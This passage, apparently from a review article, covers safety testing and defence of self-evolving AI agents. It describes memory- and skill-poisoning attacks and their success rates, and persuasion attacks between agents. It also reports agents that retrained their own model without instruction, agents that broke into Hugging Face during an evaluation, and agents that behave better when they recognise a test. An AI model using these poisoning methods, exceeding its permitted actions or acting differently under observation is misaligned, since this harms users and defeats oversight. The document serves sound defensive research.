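With p at 2%, the chance of at least one harmful act in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The chance passes 50% after 35 tasks. If the agent acts on the entry only a quarter of the times it retrieves it, the chance over 100 tasks falls to 39%. Deleting the entry after 20 tasks cuts the 87% to 33%.

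### How often poisoned memories take effect

*MemoryDojo* measures each of these steps separately. An agent built on GPT-5.6-Luna worked through sequences of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The attacker added text to a single tool result during the first task and did nothing afterwards. The researchers repeated this with five memory systems, first with plain text and then with text that another model had refined by trial and error for each system. These are the results in the later tasks, with plain and then refined text:

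| Memory system | Tasks in which the agent retrieved the poison | Tasks with the harmful act | Sequences with at least one harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Graphiti | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |
| Letta | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
| Memora | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |

Four of the systems stored the plain text in some form nearly every time, so the differences arose mostly after storage. Graphiti, for instance, could store the poison word for word and then return other facts when the agent searched. With refined text, between 37% and 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included a copy the agent had written after the attack.

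The attacker in this experiment needs to control only one document or message that the agent reads, and has no access to the agent's instructions, its memory or any later task. To refine the text, the attacker must also know which memory system the agent uses and be able to practise on something similar. Refined text also worked on three other models, though its success varied.

An agent with a long history is harder to poison. The researchers filled the agents' memories with about 50 ordinary conversations before running longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of task. With Letta, the harmful act no longer occurred. With Memora, it occurred in only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of the sequences included at least one such task.

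The sequences averaged about 21 tasks after the attack. If the independence assumption held and each task had a 5.3% chance of harm, about 68% of sequences of that length would contain at least one harmful act. The observed share was 45%, which suggests that some agents repeat the harmful act while others never commit it, although differences in sequence length explain part of the gap. The formula therefore probably overstates how many agents an attacker reaches and understates how often an affected agent misbehaves.

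How a memory system condenses experience also affects how well attacks work. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read an attacker's web pages during ordinary tasks and then moved on to unrelated ones. Planted commands took effect about 77% of the time when the memory kept its raw history, but only 3% to 15% of the time when the agent first condensed its experience into lessons. Ordinary planted text disappeared once a limited memory filled up, but text that made the agent keep renewing it survived all 20 later rounds. That persistence depends on the attacker's page staying available. The test gave agents with a searchable memory 300 rounds of exposure, far more contact than most attackers could expect.

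### Skills learned from planted experience

A poisoned skill can affect many agents if they share what they learn. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied SkillClaw, a system that turns the work records of many users into common skills. The attacker could read an existing skill and contribute records, but couldn't edit the skill or see other people's records. Three planted records among 30 put the attacker's behaviour into the new skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). On a second system, Trace2Skill, this happened in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%).

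Repeating the planted record made the attack much more successful. One planted record among 30 succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two in 21, and three in all 25. Three records still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials when the batch grew to 100. A system that learns from experience should ignore accidents and keep patterns that recur, so someone who can make a false pattern recur can get the system to keep it. The planted records also worked far better when they presented the unwanted behaviour as the reason a task had succeeded. When it appeared only as an isolated step, it entered the skill in 8 of 25 trials.

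These tests covered one update, and the researchers switched off SkillClaw's two optional quality checks in the main trials. They looked for the behaviour in the skill's text without running the skill. The 91.0% therefore measures how often a bad lesson became a written instruction, and the rate of actual harm could be much lower.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) later reported a very different result. The same attack never produced the complete behaviour in 18 attempts on Trace2Skill and another system. In the same paper, *SkillJack* (2026), an attack that hides a harmful action in experience that looks useful, succeeded in 3 of 18 attempts.

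If the true success rate on Trace2Skill were 61.5%, nine failures in a row would be unlikely to occur by chance, happening about once in 5,000 tries. But Chen, Jiang and colleagues had found a rate of only 18.7% there for behaviours that weaken safety checks, and at that rate nine failures in a row have a 16% chance. The choice of behaviour, or the stricter requirement that all of it survive, could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues were also promoting a competing attack, so they had little reason to make the older attacks work as well as possible.

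Their own attack uses no false experiences. Suppose the junior bidder has often promised small shops delivery in 14 days, and kept the promise. An attacker could select these successes, credit them to the 14-day promise and leave out that the shops were small. The agent would then learn to promise 14 days to everyone. Zhang and colleagues report a 95.7% success rate for this method, and every record they used passed verification. *OEP* (2026) similarly uses experiences that are correct where the agent had them but harmful elsewhere. However, the attacker in *SkillPoison* can choose which successful records the agent learns from and attach explanations to them, which requires much more access than publishing a web page.

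Agents can also spread a poisoned skill themselves. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, agents adopted malicious public code directly. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that read skills from a shared library as examples for writing their own. The attacker only needed permission to publish in the library. Across six models and 153 software tasks, agents wrote and saved a new malicious skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. The libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the attacker had planted.

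The measure seems to include some harmless copying, because the rate was at most 32 percentage points higher than in a comparison without the harmful code. More importantly, after the researchers removed the planted skills, three of the six models kept copying malicious skills that agents had written earlier. One of the three, Qwen3, still did so in 68% of tasks in the fifth round.

None of these studies tests deliberately false customer ratings. Shao and colleagues' service agent learned to grant refunds, which suggests that such ratings could work as an attack, but that experiment had no attacker.

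### A simulated New York

In the attacks above, the attacker's text affects the agent through its memory or skills. In *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), the attackers talk to their targets, and both sides retrain their models. The simulation places 150 Blue agents on a simplified map of New York, where each tries to reach a destination while avoiding billboards. The 100 Red agents try to persuade them to pass the billboards, which earns advertising revenue. The agents don't know who belongs to which side.

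All 250 agents start from the small model Qwen3-4B. After each simulation, the researchers label journeys as desirable or undesirable, and a larger model expands these into 3,600 desirable and 1,500 undesirable examples. They then train the two sides separately with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which, unlike DPO, needs only a label for each example. KTO gives an answer y to a prompt x the implicit reward

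r = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a reference copy and β plays the same role as in DPO. Training pushes r above a baseline for desirable examples and below it for undesirable ones. For Blue agents, each undesirable example counts 2.23 times, which roughly makes up for their smaller number. The trained agents then run a new simulation, whose journeys replace the old data.

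These are the results for the original model and for rounds 2 to 10:

| Version | Reached destination | Visited a billboard | Reached destination without a billboard | Followed bad advice | Followed good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 76.0% | 17.3% | 7% | 12% |
| Round 2 | 47.3% | 81.3% | 10.7% | 9% | 16% |
| Round 3 | 42.0% | 82.0% | 12.7% | 6% | 12% |
| Round 4 | 50.0% | 77.3% | 18.0% | 8% | 15% |
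| Round 5 | 55.3% | 78.7% | 16.0% | 9% | 13% |
| Round 6 | 44.7% | 81.3% | 12.0% | 6% | 14% |
| Round 7 | 44.7% | 76.7% | 14.7% | 6% | 13% |
| Round 8 | 44.7% | 70.7% | 24.0% | 6% | 17% |
| Round 9 | 46.0% | 77.3% | 17.3% | 6% | 15% |
| Round 10 | 57.3% | 76.0% | 18.0% | 7% | 16% |

According to the abstract, the best policy raised task success from 46.0% to 57.3%, while susceptibility remained high at 70.7%. These figures come from different rounds. The most agents reached their destination in round 10, but as many visited billboards as before training. Round 8 was the safest, but slightly fewer agents arrived than under the original policy.

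Sinha and colleagues see this as a persistent trade-off between finishing the task and resisting persuasion. But across the ten versions, the rates of arrivals and billboard visits are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12, whereas a general trade-off should make them rise together. The experiment shows only that training didn't produce one version that was best at both. Even that could be partly luck, because with 150 agents per round, chance could easily produce differences of five points between versions.

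The agents were also easier to persuade than their rejection rates suggest. They rejected more than 90% of the bad advice in every round, but they also rejected at least 83% of the good advice, so they were mostly ignoring advice of both kinds. Among agents that first rejected a bad suggestion, 84.6% later visited a billboard. Sinha and colleagues conclude that persuasion works gradually. They found that 56.6% of agents with one Red contact visited a billboard, compared with 94.8% of those with several.

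An agent that wanders longer will meet more Red agents and pass more billboards, even if it ignores what they tell it. The susceptibility rate counts every visit to a billboard location, and there was no simulation without Red agents to show how many visits would happen anyway. The Red agents were also learning, so the Blue agents may have improved more than the table suggests. Testing each Blue version against the original Red agents would separate the effect of the Blue agents' learning from that of the Red agents'.

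Training rewarded the blue agents for avoiding billboards, so their self-evolution was constrained to some extent. The result is modest evidence that including a safety goal in the feedback may not be enough when the other side also adapts.

The researchers decided when to retrain these models, but a coding agent reportedly made that decision itself. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the security lab Irregular reported in September 2026 that the agent, asked only to fix an application's wrong answers, retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and the agent.

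### When adaptation helps each side

Learning helps a defender when harm shows up in the feedback and the agent can trace it to its cause. If the user notices the forwarded invoice and complains, the agent can delete the false preference and stop trusting similar emails. If nobody notices, the false preference looks more reliable each time the agent uses it in a successful task.

In a simple model, a poisoned entry spreads when each use is more likely to copy it than to get it noticed and deleted. Suppose each use has a probability c of creating a new copy and a probability d of leading someone to notice and delete the entry. On average, the agent uses the entry 1/d times before it is deleted, which creates c/d copies. If c is 20% and d is 10%, each entry leaves two copies on average. If d rises to 30%, the average falls to 0.67 and the poison dies out. This could explain why some models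 in *EVOMAL* stayed infected while others recovered, although Wu and colleagues didn't measure these probabilities.

Condensing an agent's experience can help either defenders or attackers. It filtered out most of the crude commands in *Zombie Agents*, but *SkillJack* reports that better-disguised material survives and ends up looking like the agent's own knowledge. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Restricting what an agent saves and retrieves would therefore sacrifice some of that performance.

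A defence that learns can become a target. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that writes new rules after real attacks. An attacker can stage a genuine attack so that the defence learns a rule that is too broad. For instance, after one harmful attachment it might start blocking all attachments. The rule still stops the original attack, so it would pass a test that only repeats known attacks, even though users can no longer do their work.

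## How to test an agent that keeps changing

When a fixed agent passes a safety test, the result holds as long as the agent does the same kind of work, but a self-evolving agent's result applies only to the version tested, which the next update may replace. Suppose a bidding agent makes no false promises in a test of 300 bids, then loses a real bid and rewrites its instructions. The new instructions are untested, and the agent wrote them in response to a loss that wasn't part of the test.

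Testing the evolution function makes more sense than testing a single version of the agent, because that version is only one of many the function could have produced. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for self-improving programs. A test of one trained model estimates how that model will score on new examples, while a test of the training procedure estimates the average score over fresh runs. A procedure that does well on average can still produce a bad model, and one good model is weak evidence about the procedure.

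Testers also have to specify the incentives, because the result depends on whether lies succeed. A useful result would be something like "in a market where clients catch 5% of lies, the agent became less honest in 12 of 40 runs".

### A protocol in eight steps

1. Measure a baseline. Before the agent changes anything, record how often it breaks each norm and how well it does its job. Most sessions in the Bidding Arena contained lies before the agents' first rewrite, and without a baseline, those lies could have looked like a result of evolution.
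2. Keep a frozen control. Give the same tasks, in the same order, to a copy that can't change. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, did this in EvoPathBench, a test of trading agents. Their control scored worse on 23.6% of test episodes when it repeated them later, although nothing about it had changed. Only a decline larger than the control's is evidence of drift.
3. Run the evolution several times. Start a number of copies from the same version and let each evolve separately, because one lucky lie early on can send a run in a different direction.
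4. Reward norm-breaking in some of the environments. Include markets where lies win, markets where they lose, and tasks that the agent can't complete by permitted means. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how often an agent correctly gives up on impossible tasks and how often it wrongly gives up on feasible ones. Otherwise an agent that abandons everything would look safe.
5. Repeat a fixed safety test at intervals. At each checkpoint, copy the agent, switch off further changes in the copy, test it and delete it. The topics, difficulty and scoring rules stay the same, and the evolving agent never sees the questions or its score. The run should be long, since Shao and colleagues' service agent looked stable until round 60.
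6. Use fresh cases each time. Write new questions of the same kinds for every checkpoint. A small unchanging set also helps when comparing versions, as long as it never influences which changes the agent keeps.
7. Test whether the change transfers to new tasks. In EvoPathBench, agents using a method called SkillOpt scored 0.76 above the control on episodes similar to those they had learned from. They scored 0.27 below it when the researchers changed how the agents observed the market or whom they traded against. A harmful lesson could likewise go unnoticed among clothing shops and do damage in a hospital.
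8. Remove the memory. Run the same version with and without what it has learned. If the violations disappear, the memory contributed to them.

The fourth step also requires strict isolation from the outside world. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, given a narrow task in a hacking evaluation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

In the last step, testers have to switch the memory off themselves. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark, PASB, in which agents decided what to save. The agents later failed in 71.9% of the episodes in which they had saved something and 45.0% of those in which they hadn't. The saved material may have caused the difference, but the agents may also have saved more in episodes that were already going badly.

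Das and colleagues point out that to attribute violations to one memory entry or tool, testers need an agent that differs from the evolved one only in that item. With 20 suspect entries, testers could remove half, check whether the violations stop, and keep halving the list of suspect entries. This takes at most five rounds if a single entry is responsible, but it can fail if two entries cause violations only together.

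### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an agent breaks a norm with probability p in each test case. The chance of seeing no violations in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 clean cases give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate. Other numbers of clean results give these bounds:

| Clean results in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
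|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A bidder with a 1% violation rate would still make about ten false promises in 1,000 bids. The bound also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the agent's real work. If the 300 cases are slight variations on ten scenarios, they may provide little more information than ten independent cases.

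The same table applies to runs of the evolution function. If the agent stays honest in all ten of ten runs, up to 26% of future runs could still go wrong, no matter how many questions each version answered. We learn very little about the procedure from testing 300 cases at the end of a single run, though we learn a lot about that one version. With three runs, a common number in this research, there is a 51% chance of missing a failure that occurs in a fifth of all runs.

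Slow drift is harder to detect than a complete collapse. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps of harmless work. Testers would need about 4,300 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of three percentage points between two versions, assuming each version gets a separate sample of cases. Testing both versions on the same new cases or looking for a trend across many checkpoints can reduce that number.

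### Gates that make many decisions

Each proposed change could be a harmful one that the admission gate wrongly passes. If the gate passes 1% of harmful changes and its errors are independent, it has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of passing at least one of 100 harmful changes. But the errors may well not be independent. If the gate can't detect a certain kind of harm, it will pass that kind every time, and an agent that keeps trying new changes may eventually make one that causes it.

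Wu and colleagues show that errors accumulate quickly when the gate tests each change on only a few tasks. They simulated 2,000 runs of a program that adjusted the settings of a numerical method over 40 rounds. When the gate compared the old and new settings on eight sampled tasks, in 76.5% of runs it accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. Fewer runs accepted a harmful change, because some of these changes were neutral.

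Their remedy is an error budget for the whole run. If the total allowed chance of a mistake is δ, the kth test may use

δ / [k(k + 1)]

of it. With δ at 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the hundredth only 0.0005%. The total never exceeds 5%, however long the run continues. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on this method and rejects a change whenever the evidence is unclear. Its gate may therefore end up blocking every change indefinitely.

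The test can work like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and each new case is a bet that the change is an improvement. If the change doesn't help, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the stake has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. A gate that accepts the change only when the stake reaches 40 therefore has at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a change that doesn't help, even if it checks the stake after every case. Ordinary significance tests don't allow such repeated checking.

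*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a more permissive budget, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent unacceptably worse, rather than the chance of accepting any such change. On question answering and programming, when the gate accepted every apparent gain, 45.59% of accepted changes made the agent worse. The paper's method reduced this to 2.78%. That seems a reasonable compromise for task performance, but it may not be for safety, because at that rate an agent that accepts 40 changes will on average accept about one bad one, and that change could remove a norm.

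A stricter gate also isn't necessarily more accurate. When Lin and colleagues added safeguards to a gate in EvoPathBench, its rate of harmful acceptances fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but its rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. In both versions, the gate's evaluations agreed with later results on unseen episodes about 56% of the time, so it became safer mainly by accepting fewer changes. All of these experiments measure skill, so they don't show how well the same gates would detect dishonesty.

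### Why reused cases mislead

Suppose a gate selects the change with the lowest measured violation rate from 20 candidates, each of which would leave the agent breaking a norm in 10% of cases. On a set of 300 cases, chance typically moves each candidate's measured rate by about 1.7 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the selected candidate will have a measured rate of about 6.8% on average. Its rate on 300 fresh cases would be about 10%, so the apparent one-third reduction in violations is due to chance.

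If the gate uses the same cases in every round, it keeps selecting changes that happen to pass those cases, and the earlier calculations no longer hold. The 1% bound from 300 clean cases assumes that those cases had no influence on the agent. If earlier versions had to pass the same 300 cases to be kept, a clean result shows only that the agent passes those cases. For the same reason, a gate that wrongly passes 1% of harmful changes on fresh cases could pass many more on reused ones.

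Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, as Wei and colleagues point out, because each decision to keep or reject a change passes some information about the test cases to the next version.

Some methods reuse cases more safely, but they provide weaker guarantees. Wu and colleagues let a gate draw cases at random from a fixed pool, as long as it draws them after the candidate is final. The result then holds only for that pool. Gao and colleagues require stronger evidence when a case may have appeared before. Their guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reuse can inflate the scores.

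### Generalisation, retention and acceptance

Wei and colleagues distinguish three things a test might establish about a changing agent. They measure performance on each task as a loss between 0 and 1, and testers could set the loss to 1 whenever the agent breaks a norm.

Expected generalisation concerns how well an agent does on new tasks of the kind it has already learned from. Suppose one of the original tasks were replaced with another and every later update were rerun. If the final agent's loss on the removed task would change by β on average, the expected gap between its loss on the original tasks and its loss on new ones is at most β. The bound applies to the average over many runs, so a particular agent can do much worse.

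Retention means that the agent still performs well on earlier kinds of task after learning new ones. If each update is allowed to increase the loss on an old kind of task by up to ε, n updates can increase it by up to nε. For example, if an agent breaks a norm in 1% of cases and each update is allowed to add half a percentage point, it could break that norm in 21% of cases after 40 updates.

High-probability acceptance is a guarantee about the changes that a gate lets through. In each of T rounds, the gate compares up to K candidates with the current version on m fresh tasks. Let Δ be the true difference in loss between a candidate and the current version, and Δ̂ the measured difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparison satisfies

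Δ ≤ Δ̂ + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

The gate accepts a candidate only if the right-hand side is below zero, so the measured improvement must exceed the square root.

This is very demanding. With one candidate in each of 100 rounds, 300 tasks per round and δ at 5%, a candidate has to reduce the loss by more than 22.5 percentage points. If the agent breaks a norm in 10% of cases, no change could reduce the rate by that much, so the gate would reject every candidate. To accept a measured improvement of five points, the gate would need about 6,100 fresh tasks per round, or over 600,000 in total.

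For safety, it may be more practical to limit the violation rate directly. To have at most a 5% chance of accepting any version with a violation rate of 1% or higher over 100 rounds, each version would have to complete about 760 fresh cases without a violation. But a version that breaks the norm only once in 1,000 cases would still fail this test about half the time.

Wei and colleagues' acceptance rule also covers only the average over earlier kinds of task. If a bidder became two points more honest with nine types of client and ten points less honest with a tenth, its average honesty would still rise by 0.8 points. Testers who care about the tenth type have to check it separately.

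### Benchmarks that follow agents over time

The survey by Chen and colleagues finds that most safety benchmarks observe only one stage in an agent's development, such as whether it saves a harmful memory or carries out a harmful action. It identifies three that follow harm across several stages:

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| HarnessSafe | How far harm progresses in 328 cases, across seven kinds of stored material and seven agent frameworks |
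| SkillMisevo-Bench | Whether an unsafe skill appears, whether the agent retrieves it, and whether it causes harm in a new session |
| EVOMAL | Whether agents copy malicious skills, and whether the copying continues after researchers remove the originals |

HarnessSafe can distinguish agents that look the same in an ordinary test. Two of the frameworks it tested had similar attack success rates, but their defences stopped attacks at different stages. The stage matters because an agent that blocks only the final action still has the harmful memory.

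SkillMisevo-Bench gives each combination of agent and learning method 225 malicious tasks, 225 ordinary tasks and 75 tasks in new sessions. All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in new sessions. In a closer study of two combinations, the attack success rate in new sessions was 16.0% without any malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, so the malicious tasks can account for only part of the harm.

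None of the three benchmarks fully records the changes an agent considered and rejected, or follows agents through ordinary use. They also don't establish that every copy of a harmful item is gone, or that the harm doesn't return once the agent resumes learning over a wider range of tasks. Chen and colleagues recommend letting a repaired agent keep changing for a set number of updates and then testing it again.

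A separate test without attackers would show how often an agent drifts because of its own choices. Das and colleagues' SEABench has no attacker, but it searches for failures, so its results are a poor guide to how common failures are. EvoPathBench has a better design for estimating change, with 1,800 task sequences and six checkpoints in each, but it measures trading skill. Researchers could use the same design with honesty questions at the checkpoints.

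Chen and colleagues propose three measures for such tests. When changes are given a more lasting or powerful role, the safe promotion rate is the share of them that stay within the agent's limits. Boundary drift compares the agent's current answers to a fixed set of safety questions with its original answers, but doesn't measure whether they are better or worse. Negative-evidence coverage is the share of refusals, failures and corrections that the agent considers when choosing its next change. This last measure seems especially promising, since Zhao and colleagues found that agents became less unsafe when their memories included refusals. Nobody has yet established how well any of the three predicts harm.

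### Judges, recognised tests and simulated incentives

Most of these tests rely on a language model to decide whether the agent broke a norm. Wei and colleagues allow for the judge's errors by adding 2η to the right-hand side of their acceptance rule, where η is the largest possible difference between the judged loss and the true loss for any version. If η is five percentage points, a candidate has to look ten points better than the rule would otherwise require. Testers can estimate η only by comparing the judge with something more reliable, such as human reviewers or a program that checks the facts.

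A judge can also become less accurate as the agent changes. Suppose it misses 20% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers. If the agent lies in 5% of its answers, the judge will flag 5.9% of them all. The agent then evolves to lie in 10% of its answers, but in vaguer language, so the judge now misses 60% of the lies. The judge will flag 5.8% of answers, and the agent will look slightly more honest even though it lies twice as often. A single check of the judge, like the one on the auditor in the bidding study, can't detect this decline in accuracy, so people should check a sample of answers at every checkpoint, including answers that the judge considered honest.

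The judge may also change, for instance when its developer releases a new version or when a system rewrites its own evaluator along with the agent. A higher score could then reflect a more lenient judge. Chen and colleagues recommend recording the versions of both the agent and the judge. Testers can also keep the agent's old answers and rescore them with the new judge.

An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it breaks a norm in 20% of ordinary cases but in only 2% of the cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 11%. If a later version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 3.8%, although the agent's behaviour in ordinary work hasn't improved. A frozen control doesn't correct for this, because only the evolving agent gets better at recognising tests.

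Deleting the tested copies at least prevents the agent from remembering earlier tests. Testers can also base their cases on real work and mix them with ordinary tasks. To find out whether the agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, they could present the same case once as an obvious test and once as normal business. A large difference in behavior would be a reason to distrust the main results, but a small one might only mean that the agent recognized both as tests.

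Finally, simulated incentives may differ from real ones. In the earlier bidding example, deception stopped being profitable between a 10% and a 15% detection rate, so a simulation that gets the rate wrong by five points may predict drift in the wrong direction. A better test would run the evolution function at several detection rates to find the rate below which agents drift toward dishonesty. Testers could then ask whether real clients detect deception more or less often than that, which is easier than building a realistic market.

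Rivals are also hard to simulate. In half of EvoPathBench's markets, prices respond to the agents' trades, but the five opponents never change their strategies. Real competitors would adapt, and some might start lying because the agent did. Simulated clients are easier to check because researchers can give real people the same choices, as El and Zou did with their sales pitches. But a short study with people won't show whether clients become warier after months of broken promises.

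## Technical limits on what an agent may change

Tests can detect an agent's drift but don't stop it. To stop it, developers can intervene at several points in the cycle θ′ = f(θ, τ, r). They can add warnings to the text the agent reads, restrict how it learns, check each change before it takes effect, or keep some controls outside θ, where the agent can't alter them.

### Warnings in the prompt

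Adding a warning is the cheapest measure, and Shao and colleagues tried it on most of the problems they had found. They told the coding agent SE-Agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently. It then refused 107 of the 160 malware requests, up from 87. These are the results of all their fixes:

| What had evolved | Measure | Before evolution | After evolution | After the fix |
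|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Refusal rate on malware requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of well-rated actions | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusal rate on malware requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools taken from the internet | Refusal rate on malicious projects | not applicable | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Model | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

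The warnings about memory and workflow each recovered only about a quarter of the lost safety. The warning about tools, which told agents to refuse any project they found unsafe, worked much better. The figures in the table are for Qwen3-235B. With the same warning, Gemini-2.5-Flash improved slightly more, from 2.70% to 68.5%, and the older Qwen2.5-72B improved much less. Shao and colleagues suggest that stronger models already have the ability to analyse code and that the warning activates it.

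However, all 371 projects in that test contained malicious code. A model that rejected every project would also have scored well, so the result doesn't show whether agents could still adopt safe projects.

Warnings probably help most where the harm isn't obvious. In the tests with misleading records of success, Claude-4-Sonnet made no unsafe choices in ten finance cases, even without a warning, but it made unsafe choices in all ten customer-service cases. When a patient had been shot, it reasoned that medical ethics had to override the satisfaction scores in its memory, but an unnecessary refund doesn't prompt that kind of reasoning.

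A warning also has to be in the right place. The researchers could add one to the ensemble step only because they had discovered that this step was selecting harmful code. If the search had produced a different workflow, they would have had to find its weak point first. An agent that rewrites its own textual policy could also delete the warning, though none of these experiments allowed that. Even a warning that stays in place can fail. Bidders who were advised to be honest still lied in about 40% of their turns.

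### Safety training after evolution

If an agent has retrained its model, developers can train the model again for safety. Shao and colleagues did this to one of their self-trained models, using DPO with 1,000 pairs of answers. Of the 400 HarmBench requests, the model handled 256 safely before evolution, 238 after evolution, and 251 after the DPO training.

It therefore recovered 13 of the 18 lost safe answers, a larger share than the warnings about memory and workflow did. But with such small numbers, much of the difference could be due to chance. The method also requires outside data and human supervision, and the agent's next round of self-training may undo its effect.

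Filtering the training data wouldn't have prevented the loss of safety. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the programming problems and solutions that one model had generated for itself. When they trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning, its safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after training with the original method. Since harmless data can weaken refusals, limiting how training changes the network is a more promising approach.

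### Anchoring the features behind refusals

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, propose a limit of this kind, called circuit-anchored evolution. It starts with a transcoder, a tool that breaks down the activity inside a network into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, the researchers estimate how much it contributes to a refusal:

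contribution = (effect of a small increase in the feature on the log-probability of refusing) × (how active the feature is)

The analysis used 1,429 prompts from three collections. The features that mattered in all three formed a "safety circuit" containing between 1.2% and 1.8% of all features. Switching it off in a small Llama model cut the refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%. Scaling an equal number of random features had no consistent effect.

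The circuit stays fixed while the agent trains. At each step, the method compares the circuit's activity on 64 reference inputs with its activity in the original model, and training maximises

task score − λ × (change in the safety circuit)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one simple version, a feature that moves a distance d from its original activity adds d²/2σ² to the penalty, where σ is its normal spread. Moving by σ costs 0.5 and moving by 2σ costs 2, so small changes are cheap and large ones quickly become expensive. Changes to the other features cost nothing. The penalty in DPO, by contrast, applies to the model's whole output.

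Without the anchor, 500 steps of self-training on mathematical reasoning reduced the refusal rates of three small models from between 96% and 99% to between 70% and 75%. With the anchor, all three stayed above 95%. Liu and colleagues also tested a larger model and a longer run:

| Model and training | Safety score, without and with anchor | Capability score, without and with anchor |
|---|---|---|
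| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85%, 98.47% | 64.72%, 64.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24%, 95.81% | 45.82%, 45.37% |

These are the best results of any measure discussed here, but some of the reported details are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues give λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. When they tested different values on Llama, the refusal rate reached only about 90% at 0.5, so 0.1 seems too low to explain rates above 95%. At 0.8, the model also refused up to 18% of harmless requests, which would make many agents hard to use. Unconstrained training left two different models at exactly 69.85%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 520 test requests. That figure could be an average over several runs, but the results need independent replication.

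Liu and colleagues also prove that if the change in the circuit is at most ε, the average refusal probability changes by at most C√ε, where C is a constant. To halve this limit, training must reduce ε to a quarter of its value. But a large enough gain in task score can outweigh the penalty, so ε may not stay small. The proof also treats refusal as depending only on the circuit, but Llama still refused almost half of the harmful requests with the circuit switched off.

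The method covers only one kind of norm and one part of the agent. A circuit that produces refusals might have no effect on whether a bidder gives an honest delivery date. The penalty also does not apply to an agent that changes only its memory, as SE-Agent did.

### Gates for memories and skills

An admission gate can cover the parts of the agent that weight training doesn't touch. In the model of self-evolution that Chen and colleagues use, the system can commit a proposed change, revise it, ignore it or quarantine it. A gate on memories might work as follows for the email that falsely claimed the user wanted invoices forwarded:

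1. The agent proposes to save "the user wants invoices sent to this address" as a preference.
2. The gate traces the claim to an email from a stranger, so it saves only "an email claimed that the user wants this" and attaches the source.
3. When the agent later prepares an invoice, a second check determines whether a stranger's email may decide where invoices go. It may not, so the agent asks the user.

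A filter that checked only for harmful content would probably have passed the original sentence, because there is nothing wrong with forwarding invoices. Chen and colleagues instead recommend checking whether a change gives information more authority, widens its scope or makes it persist longer.

Shao and colleagues propose two checks for skills but didn't test either. The first scans the code of each new tool for security flaws, which might have caught the tool that let an archive overwrite system files. In the second, a model judges the tool again whenever the agent reuses it in a new context. This might have caught the tool that was adequate for removing names from customer records but not for medical ones.

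Gates make errors that add up over many decisions, and they depend on information about where a change came from. An agent may draw one lesson from ten experiences, only one of which involved a stranger. The safe rule is to trust the lesson no more than its least trusted source. But a customer-service agent learns almost everything from strangers, so a strict version of this rule would prevent most of its learning.

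### Safety tools with flaws of their own

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a gate for tools works. The paper's system, EVOLVE, protects an agent by writing a short program for each new kind of risk. The program reads the user's request and the agent's planned action, and reports whether it detects a danger. EVOLVE keeps and reuses these programs, merging similar ones.

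Many of the new safety tools had security flaws, even though the instructions listed ten kinds to avoid. With two of the models, an average of more than 20% of the tools had flaws, and in one group half did. One tool, written for a request to share genetic test results with a doctor, copied sensitive information into a log file.

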